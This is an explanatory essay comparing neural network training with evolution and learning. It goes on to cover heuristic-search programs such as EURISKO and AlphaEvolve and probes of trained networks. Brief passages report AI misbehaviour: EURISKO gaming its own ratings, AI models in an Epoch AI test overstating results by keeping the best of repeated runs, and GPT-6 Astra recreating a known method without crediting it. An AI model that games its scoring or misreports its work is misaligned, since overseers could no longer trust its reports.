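The ants' lineage therefore probably discovered its rule in Popper's broad sense, though this has not been proven. The explanation came instead from Buffon's geometry and from the biologists who realised that an ant could use it.

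## Whether training a neural network resembles evolution

Like the ants' lineage, a trained neural network ends up with rules that it didn't have at the start and that nobody wrote. This makes training look like a fast form of evolution. But animals also learn rules within their own lifetimes, and some critics of the comparison think training is more like that.

### The steps compared

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Training by gradient descent |
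|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes in a population | One animal's actions and the connections in its brain | The parameters of one network |
| What faces the test | Whole organisms, over their lives | Single actions and expectations | The network's outputs on a batch of examples |
| What lasts | Genes of organisms that left more offspring | Changes to the brain, until the animal dies | Changes to the parameters |
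| What one test reveals | How many offspring a variant left | What followed an action or event | How the loss depends on each parameter |
| Who chose the test | Nobody | Nobody, though past selection shaped what feels good or bad | Engineers |

Training a neural network by gradient descent gets far more information from each test than natural selection does. In a network with a billion parameters, making a random change and measuring the loss again gives one number, which shows whether the change helped. Gradient descent uses the same examples to calculate a billion slopes, one for each parameter. Mutation and selection can follow the same slope on average, as Whitelam and colleagues proved, but much less efficiently. With n parameters, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length in the steepest direction, or about one part in 32,000 for a billion parameters.

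Training also uses individual cases. When a language model trains on a text, the program compares each of the model's predictions with the actual next word. Natural selection responds only to total performance, as in Valiant's model.

The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals. That alone doesn't rule out the comparison, but engineers can change the loss if they decide it favoured the wrong behaviour in a trained network, whereas nobody revises what selection favours in a wild species this way.

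### Two nested loops

Nielson and Elton (2021) make the fullest case that training resembles evolution in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*. They broaden Campbell's theory into a general procedure: start with a problem, generate possible solutions, measure how well they work, keep the better ones, and repeat. The solutions don't have to be random or descend from one another. For example, when something blocks a paramecium, a single-celled organism, it tries other directions until it finds a clear one and keeps going that way.

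According to Nielson and Elton, training a neural network follows this recipe in two nested loops. In the outer loop, engineers start with random parameters and try out settings such as the size of each training step. In the inner loop, the program measures the loss, calculates its slope, adjusts the parameters and repeats until the loss stops falling. The outer loop drives the inner one, much as one selector governs another in Campbell's hierarchy.

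To make gradient descent fit, they openly drop "blind" from "blind variation", a term they think has caused confusion. A gradient step goes in a particular direction because that direction lowers the loss, whereas blind variation occurs regardless of whether it helps. Engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random sample of examples, which makes the steps somewhat erratic, but the steps still tend to reduce the loss.

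Even setting blindness aside, the inner loop involves little selection. Ordinary gradient descent calculates one new set of parameters and moves to it without checking whether it is better than the old set. In the earlier example with a single parameter w, subtracting 0.05 times the slope lowered the loss. If the multiplier is 0.3 instead, w jumps from 1 to 5.8 and the loss rises from 16 to about 31. The program continues from there, and every further step raises the loss. An engineer who notices will abandon the run and try a smaller multiplier, which is variation and selection in the outer loop.

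The outer loop therefore resembles evolution more closely, especially since the initial parameters are random. But it may contribute little to large models. According to OpenAI's report on its model GPT-4, which the AI researcher Quintin Pope quotes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, extensive tuning is not feasible for very large training runs. OpenAI instead predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

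The "lottery ticket hypothesis" gives Nielson and Elton better support. According to this hypothesis, a large network with random parameters already contains some smaller networks that are well suited to the task, and much of training consists of finding them. Other researchers got good performance from a large random network just by choosing which connections to use, without changing any parameters. If ordinary training works this way, the random starting parameters provide blind variation and training selects from it. But the existence of good smaller networks does not show that ordinary training relies mainly on finding them.

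Nielson and Elton also looked for methods that learn without variation and selection. One is an exact way to fit a line to data. For a line through the origin, the best slope is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x². The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7) give 31/14, or about 2.2, without trying out any slopes. This kind of calculation takes too much computation in large problems, so people often use gradient descent instead. Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think that all knowledge comes from variation and selection.

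In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, the machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani objects that their definition is loose enough to cover every algorithm in a standard textbook. He argues that it even covers naive Bayes, a simple statistical method they had offered as an exception. A naive Bayes spam filter calculates one score for "spam" and one for "not spam", then keeps the higher. One could therefore say that it generates two solutions and selects the better one.

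Masrani is right that the definition is very broad, but he describes how a naive Bayes filter classifies a message, not how it learns. The filter learns by counting how often each word appears in spam and in other messages, which does not involve competing solutions, so the exception still holds. Nielson replied in 2023 that the paper was meant to test Campbell's theory, and that he took "blind" to cover any kind of variation. Elton accepted that the framework was, for the time being, too "meta" to yield anything interesting.

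### Training as learning within a lifetime

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, find evolution outside the training run, among the algorithms that researchers publish. The algorithms differ, new papers borrow features from old ones, and some features spread while others die out. This variation is guided, because researchers usually have reasons for trying a new design. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that they don't yet know what plays the role of genes.

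They liken training to the development of an individual, and specifically to the growth of blood vessels. Cells that need oxygen send out signals and vessels grow in response, so genes don't position each vessel. Similarly, training adjusts a network's parameters to the data, without researchers setting each one.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, draws the same parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The code that engineers write corresponds to an animal's genome, training corresponds to the animal's learning, and the trained player corresponds to the adult. The engineers take the place of evolution, which has no counterpart within the program.

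Selection changed how Dunlap and Stephens's fruit flies learned, but each fly still had to learn for itself what the odour meant. Gradient descent, by contrast, puts an association directly into the parameters that produce the network's behaviour.

Byrnes thinks engineers will continue to design learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. He acknowledges GPT-3, an early large language model, as a partial exception. It could "sort of" learn from the text in its prompt, an ability its designers had not programmed.

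Pope adds that evolution discards nearly everything that animals learn. Each generation learns and dies, and the species' genes change slightly according to who reproduced. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and without culture they are all lost at death. In training, by contrast, each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced. The rate of two updates a second is a guess, but the contrast does not depend on the exact number.

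### What a genome can hold

The human genome is too small to specify all the connections in a brain, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 (cited in Kaznatcheev and Kording). The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need about 3,600 trillion bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

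The genome can encode a short rule that produces many connections, so complex instincts are still possible despite this limit. The limit is also less severe for an ant, whose brain is far smaller. But a person cannot inherit a separate instruction for each connection, so most of the detail in a human brain must come from general rules of growth, experience and chance.

Gradient descent can adjust every parameter in a network separately and does not have to pass its results through a genome. A network with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome. That is enough room for a great many narrow rules, but researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they contain such rules.

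### Sutton, Karpathy and Amodei

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks training a language model resembles nothing that animals do. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a model trained this way learns to mimic people and doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions. Animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and nobody shows them the correct action at each moment. "Squirrels don't go to school," he says, yet they can learn all about their world.

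Five days after the interview came out, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied to it in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agrees that animals almost never receive the correct action as an example to copy, but argues that they do not start from nothing. A zebra can run and follow its mother within minutes of birth. It could not do this if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program would. Evolution has already given the zebra's brain a good starting point. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can give a model a starting point by training it on text from the internet, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He likens the resulting models to ghosts because they are imperfect copies of what people have written.

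Patel challenged the comparison in a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025). He argued that DNA can't hold the details of every connection in the brain, so evolution seems to supply a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must be extremely compressed, but said that pretraining does both. It stores facts, and it also produces in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input text without changing its parameters. For example, a model that sees the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7) may predict that 4 is paired with 9. Karpathy would like to keep this ability and remove some of the stored facts, because he suspects that models rely on them too much.

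In-context learning is the best reason to compare pretraining with evolution, because gradient descent has produced something that can itself learn. But Patel's objection still applies to much of what a model acquires. Training can store the boiling point of water, or a shortcut for solving a certain kind of puzzle, directly in the parameters.

In February 2026, Patel put a version of Sutton's criticism to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026). Amodei replied that language models start with random parameters and need trillions of words, far more than any person encounters, whereas human brains start with much of their structure in place. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. Patel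 then asked why companies build special environments to train models on particular kinds of software if models learn so well in context. Amodei answered that the aim is to give models enough variety that their skills generalise.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what a process provides from how it works. Karpathy and Amodei compare pretraining to evolution because both provide a starting point for later learning. Byrnes and Pope focus more on what each process changes, and in that respect training is closer to learning within a lifetime. Neither comparison shows how similar gradient descent is to the way brains learn, which nobody fully understands.

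By November 2025, Karpathy was putting more emphasis on the test. *The space of minds*, an essay on his blog, suggests that natural selection gave animals "survival heuristics" such as fear and disgust because one serious failure could kill them. Language models are instead under pressure to imitate text, to guess what will earn a reward in training, and to please users, since companies compare versions by how many people use them. These pressures could produce flattery rather than fear. The essay offers no measurements, but it gives a good reason to expect networks and animals to have different heuristics even where similar mechanisms produced them.

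### Instinct or habit

An animal has an instinct because its ancestors' genes did well, and a habit because of its own experience. A neural network's learned rule is like a habit in its origin, because it comes from the training of that particular network. The best place to look for the rule's cause is therefore the network's training data and feedback. More training can change the rule directly, whereas changing an instinct usually takes many generations of selection.

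Once training ends, though, the rule works more like an instinct. Companies usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so every copy has the same rule from its first conversation, and correcting a mistake in one conversation doesn't change the parameters for the next. People, by contrast, keep learning as adults. Byrnes remarks that without constant updating, a person would be like someone with amnesia, unable to keep track even of a conversation.

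Whether a rule is an instinct or a habit also affects what we can infer from its failures. People's taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce but is often harmful now. Some writers infer from such mismatches that AI systems will behave badly when conditions differ from those in training. Pope objects that modern people grew up and learned in modern conditions, so comparing them with their ancestors is like comparing two separate training runs, not like testing one trained model on new inputs.

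This is a good objection to treating human history as direct evidence about trained networks. It is weaker for fixed inherited rules, which later learning may not correct. It also doesn't show that networks will cope with new conditions. Out of habit, a driver used to the left side of the road may look the wrong way before crossing a street abroad. Any rule that fits a limited set of cases can fail outside them, whether it came from evolution, experience or gradient descent.

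### Copying heuristics from human text

A language model can also acquire heuristics that people already had. Suppose thousands of posts on a motoring forum say to check the battery first when a car won't start. A model that predicts these posts well can give the same advice without ever testing a car. Mechanics discovered that the rule works, while pretraining only tested whether it helped predict the next word.

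A model can therefore learn a rule because it is common in text, even if the rule is useless. A popular superstition about engines would lower the loss as much as a true rule that people repeated equally often. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts how people judge probabilities has to reproduce the systematic errors that Kahneman and Tversky found. The network's random initial parameters did not contain such rules, but its training text did, so pretraining should not be credited with discovering them.

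Genetic evolution has no close parallel to learning from text that people wrote. Bacteria can take up useful genes from other species, but they receive the working gene itself. A text usually contains only the results of a person's thinking, so a network has to develop its own way of producing similar words. It may give the same advice as a mechanic but arrive at it in a quite different way.

Human culture resembles the training of a neural network more closely than evolution does. In his interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people learn skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. The hunt has too many steps for one person to work out alone, so people copy their elders and occasionally improve the method. Sutton accepted this, but considered it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

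Cultural learning may be a small part of how an individual learns, but it has large effects over generations. Pope estimates that if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He divides his figure of 1.2 billion brain updates by 10,000, assuming that one update is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, but it illustrates how much a system can gain by starting from what others have learned.

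Some learned heuristics don't come from people. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, beat AlphaGo, which had started by learning from human games. AlphaZero's heuristics for Go must have come from its own play. Karpathy cautions that Go is a simple, closed world compared with the one people live in, so the same approach may be much harder to use elsewhere.

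Companies now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which is more like variation and selection than pretraining is. But the variation is guided, because the model that generates the answers has already been trained on human text. A language model may have learned a shortcut from that text, found it through reinforcement learning, or learned a rough version from the text and had it strengthened by reinforcement learning. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning can help distinguish these cases. But even a shortcut that appears only afterwards may have come from the text, with the model seldom using it until it was rewarded.

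## Programs that search for new heuristics

Some programs that search for heuristics record each candidate and its score, so we can compare what people put in with what the search produced. We can ask whether a heuristic was absent at the start, whether the search kept it because it worked, and whether it works beyond the cases used to select it. In a trained network, it is often hard to tell whether a shortcut came from the training text or from later trial and error.

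### EURISKO

Before EURISKO, Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It stored each concept as a few lines of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, it had a test for sets of sets, and replacing "set" with "list" turned it into one for lists of lists. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributes AM's success largely to luck. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to Lisp code often produce meaningful mathematical concepts.

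The same method failed on heuristics. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, and changing the code almost always made the heuristic useless. In EURISKO, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as one that tested whether there was enough time to use the heuristic. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of changes produced good heuristics much more often.

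EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. In one case, a heuristic had succeeded so often that EURISKO tried to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first relevance check much more often but was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which it kept permanently, prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

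In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) calls heuristics "compiled hindsight". He argues that hindsight helps only if similar actions suit similar situations and the world changes slowly enough for a rule to remain useful. The no-free-lunch theorems lead to much the same conclusion about evolved rules.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a science fiction war game. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game, a starting fleet of 20 large ships, and ways of altering it. EURISKO simulated battles and compared the fleets for differences that might explain why one had won. At first it altered the fleets at random. When it found that heavier armour, for example, tended to win, it wrote a heuristic that steered later alterations that way, so the alterations gradually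 became less random.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, EURISKO had 81 ships left after the first exchange of fire and its opponent had 15. The second exchange left 70 against 11, and the fifth destroyed the last enemy ships. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the fleet's main advantages, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different design.

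The winning design was not in the starting fleet. The game's designers had missed it too, as their own computer model had convinced them that about 20 giant ships were best. But Lenat guided the search. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and thought that neither could have won alone.

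Lenat's interventions also mean that EURISKO did not keep heuristics only because they won battles. A heuristic got one of the highest possible ratings without helping at all, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code from modification to prevent this kind of exploit.

Much of what EURISKO found was useful only under one year's rules. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 would fall to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This trick is useless for real naval design. But a more general heuristic, that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it, still applied after the rules changed and helped EURISKO design its 1982 fleet.

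Lenat also had EURISKO simulate evolving animals, with heuristics that made useful combinations of mutations more likely, such as thicker fur together with a thicker layer of fat. The animals improved quickly with these heuristics and hardly at all with random mutation. Lenat had hoped biologists would find heuristics like these in DNA, but a simulation can only show that they would help if DNA contained them.

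### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch doubts that programs of this kind create knowledge. In chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he considers robots that learn to walk by artificial evolution. A programmer typically gives such a robot legs, a set of subroutines suited to moving them, and a score for how well it walks. Random changes then only have to rearrange these well-chosen parts. If the robot learns to walk, most of the knowledge of how to do it may have come from the programmer.

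Deutsch proposed a test that removes this help. The experimenter takes a robot that is physically able to walk, starts it with random numbers instead of carefully designed subroutines, changes them blindly, and sees whether its walking ever improves. For this to work, the language of the program would have to evolve along with the robot's ability to walk.

Lenat's experience supports the objection. AM and EURISKO used similar ways of changing code, and their success depended mainly on whether the code was in a form that suited the subject. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) also admits that a program cannot go beyond the simulator it learns from. If the simulator follows Newton's laws, the program might rediscover or restate them, but it will never find Einstein's.

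One can reply that a test does not usually contain its answer in any useful sense. The Traveller rules determined which fleets would win, but the people who wrote the rules didn't know which fleets those were. Finding a consequence that nobody had noticed seems a real achievement, even if the rules already implied it.

Deutsch's check is very demanding. If a robot failed it, that would show only that evolution cannot do everything from a random start in the time available. Searches with better starting material could still contribute something. Even the foragers that evolved intermittent search would not meet his conditions, because Campeau and colleagues gave them lists of move lengths, a form well suited to describing movement. But the lists did not contain the pattern that evolved. Deutsch's objection is a good reason to examine closely what the programmer supplied, but it does not settle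 how much the search added.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary algorithms that write programs used to rely on people to specify which changes to try. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model to suggest the changes instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which works as follows:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate.
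2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database to improve, along with some others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that it can reject bad programs quickly.
5. The database keeps promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, and the loop repeats.

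FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions, partly because it uses better models and gives them more information.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection", with the language model supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness. But unlike mutations in an ant, this variation is guided, because the model has learned from human code and text which changes tend to help. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The model suggests replacing Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a variant called AdamW because it is "generally a better choice". In effect, the model supplies the rules about plausible changes that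 Lenat thought automatic programming needed.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, often by evolving search heuristics. Each new search program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs tended to make large improvements to simple or random starting points, and later ones made fine adjustments.

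AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, known since 1969, needed 49. It is easy to check that this result is new, because a language model cannot have copied a better answer than anyone had published. The heuristics that led to it are much less clearly new, because many of the changes to the search program were familiar machine learning techniques, such as adding random noise and gradually reducing it. So a search can find a new answer by combining known heuristics.

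Deutsch's worry about hidden human help also applies to AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, says that a person must provide expert instructions, a first program and an evaluator, among other things. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid answers. If the experts change the evaluator after each disappointing result, their choices become part of the search, much like Lenat's regular reviews of EURISKO's heuristics.

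### A rule for scheduling jobs

AlphaEvolve produced a heuristic, in the ordinary sense of the word, for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free, that capacity is "stranded", because no other job will fit. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using to rank machines and tested new versions in a simulator based on past workloads.

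Let c be the processor capacity a job needs divided by the amount a machine has free, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The new rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
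| A | 4 | 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| C | 20 | 5 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

Machine C does badly because the job would leave it with 18 free cores and only 1 GB of memory, so most of those cores would probably be stranded. The last two terms of the formula penalise this mismatch. They add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more otherwise. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so B beats A.

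The rule takes only a few arithmetic operations and guarantees nothing. It also involves substitution, because it measures how well a job's needs match a machine's free resources instead of working out which future jobs will fit in what is left. Because it ignores future jobs, we can guess that it might fail when many small jobs arrive first. It might spread them over the roomiest machines and leave no machine with enough space for a very large job.

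Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it did better than the old one. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had by then been in use for over a year.

The search therefore kept the rule because it worked, and the rule also works well on cases that were not used to select it. It is harder to say whether the rule was absent at the start. It improved on Google's existing rule, but the ratio of what a job needs to what a machine has free is an obvious ingredient for such a formula, and the language model may have seen similar formulas in its training data.

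AlphaEvolve also found a heuristic for dividing the large matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models into smaller pieces. The researchers used half of their matrix shapes to select the heuristic and kept the other half to test whether it generalised. The heuristic made these multiplications 23% faster on average than one designed by experts, and cut total training time by 1%.

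### How much the evolution contributes

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test whether a language model could find equally good programs without evolution. They used two tasks, fast matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Without evolution, the model received the same initial program every time and could not build on earlier successes, which made the results worse on both tasks. Using a single small language model instead of a mixture of models also made the results worse on matrix multiplication, the only task where they tried it.

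These comparisons, called ablations, show that evolution and the quality of the model both mattered on these tasks. But the researchers did not replace the language model with blind mutation, so we can't tell how much of the success came from guided variation.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about evolution after comparing systems like AlphaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent solutions and picks the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for more. Neither uses scores to decide which programs to build on, although the second discards programs that crash.

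The two findings are compatible if evolution helps on some problems and not others. Simple sampling should do well when the model already knows a good approach, or when many approaches reach the same best score. Evolution should help more when a solution needs several improvements in a row. The search program behind the 48-multiplication result, for example, took 15 successive changes. A fair test of evolution should therefore give simple sampling the same model and budget.

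In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during the search. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, covering four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, five language models, and 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They then used another language model to classify more than 10,000 changes to programs.

The most common kind of change was adjusting numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times those of other changes. The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted from the same lineage, usually only a few rounds before.

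The researchers also took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method that needed 24 trials. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the run's final result. In one problem, the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. The full run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. Much of the later evolution was therefore an inefficient way of choosing numbers, although the earlier rounds may have found the structure that made the tuning worthwhile.

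When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the model almost never wrote the same program again. But in a typical case, the new programs achieved 76% of the original score. This suggests the breakthroughs depended more on the model's knowledge and the programs in the prompt than on a lucky mutation. It also means a breakthrough program may be one of many that would have worked about as well.

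Some high scores did not carry over to new tests. On the programming problems, which had both public and hidden tests, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30% of the time. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and another lost 1,610, though both had improved on the public tests. The evidence for the scheduling rule is much stronger than for these programs, because Google tested the rule on unseen workloads and then measured its effect in use.

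### Learned reinforcement learning rules

A program can also search for a new learning rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write the rule that turns rewards into changes in a network's behaviour. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced this rule with a second neural network in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Many agents used the second network to learn games and other tasks, and an outer training loop adjusted that network so that the agents would earn more reward.

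The resulting rule did better than all existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games. It also beat several leading rules on tests that weren't used in its training. It is an exception to Byrnes's expectation that engineers would keep designing learning algorithms themselves.

No language model trained on human text proposed the rule, so it was not copied from published algorithms. Training favoured it because agents that used it earned more reward, and it also worked in unfamiliar environments. People still chose what information the second network received and what it could change, so this would not meet Deutsch's conditions. The search was not blind variation either, because the outer loop used gradients to improve the rule.

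### Results from 2026

Programs that combine language models with evolution have become widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, reports that AlphaEvolve went on general release in July 2026. Newer language models can also search for improvements by running their own experiments, without a separate evolutionary algorithm.

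One popular test is how fast a network can be trained to recognise the small images in a collection called CIFAR-10. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's model Fable set a new record by making several kinds of changes. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly adjusted settings. In every run they shortened the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, which is useful but not a new idea.

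The company Prime Intellect has set up a similar test for training a small language model, and publishes full logs of what the AI agents try. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 training steps to reach a fixed loss, and the latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. They know only that a better method exists, so readers can follow how they search for it. Even this hint gives the agents an advantage that no species has had, because they know that further search is worthwhile.

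In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the history of seven problems in improving algorithms, including CIFAR-10 and the speed of matrix multiplication. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, although language models had contributed to the records in two. It did find a marked acceleration in mathematical discovery and in finding software vulnerabilities. People had already worked on the seven problems for years, so further improvements may be harder to find there than in newer areas.

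### Testing models on a method they have not seen

It is hard to show that a language model discovered a heuristic, because its training data may have already included it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that tries to avoid this problem. The researchers chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. They asked two models whose training data did not include the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a method that would improve on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

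Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous measure, but only 15% after the researchers excluded gains from repeated runs and accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Like the con man's ten correct predictions, these scores were selected for luck rather than a better method, so the apparent gain should disappear in new runs.

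Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly recreating SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Astra had mostly recalled an existing training method, but someone who saw only its score and description might have concluded that it had invented a good new one.

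We should therefore be cautious about crediting a search that uses a language model with discovering a new heuristic. To help check that a heuristic is new, researchers can choose a problem whose solution appeared after the model's training ended, as Epoch AI did, or look for results that beat everything already published. Neither precaution rules out that the model combined methods it had read about. But combining them may itself require discovery, just as a half-wing had to change a great deal before it could be used for flying.

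The Epoch AI test covered only one training method and a few models, so it can't show how often AI systems invent useful methods. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacked ideas, because part of the difficulty was making a known method work. Astra still did not match the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

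## Heuristics found inside trained neural networks

Researchers cannot tell from a good score how a model achieved it, as with GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's test. To find out which rule a network uses, they have to look inside it. They have an advantage over biologists who study ants, because they can read every number in a network, change one and run the same input again.

### Accurate predictions from an unknown rule

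In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also covers falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

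The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it already relied on Newton's law, it should have learned this easily, but its predictions were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the mass of a single body and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

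Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar gap. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often produced a board with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal next moves as the real board. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

Despite the orbit result, the network may still have had a good rule for orbits, since one can predict a planet's next position without calculating a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never learned this well.

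Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each network received. They then used probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly in a network that received 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly in one that received only two. Whether a network resembled Kepler or Newton therefore depended on how many positions it received. The network that received 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, although it lacked Newton's law.

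### Switching parts off

A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test a rule, researchers have to interfere with the network. Transformers consist of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which move information between parts of the input, and thousands of neurons, which respond to patterns in it. A typical test has four steps:

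1. Find a candidate, such as a neuron that is very active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180.
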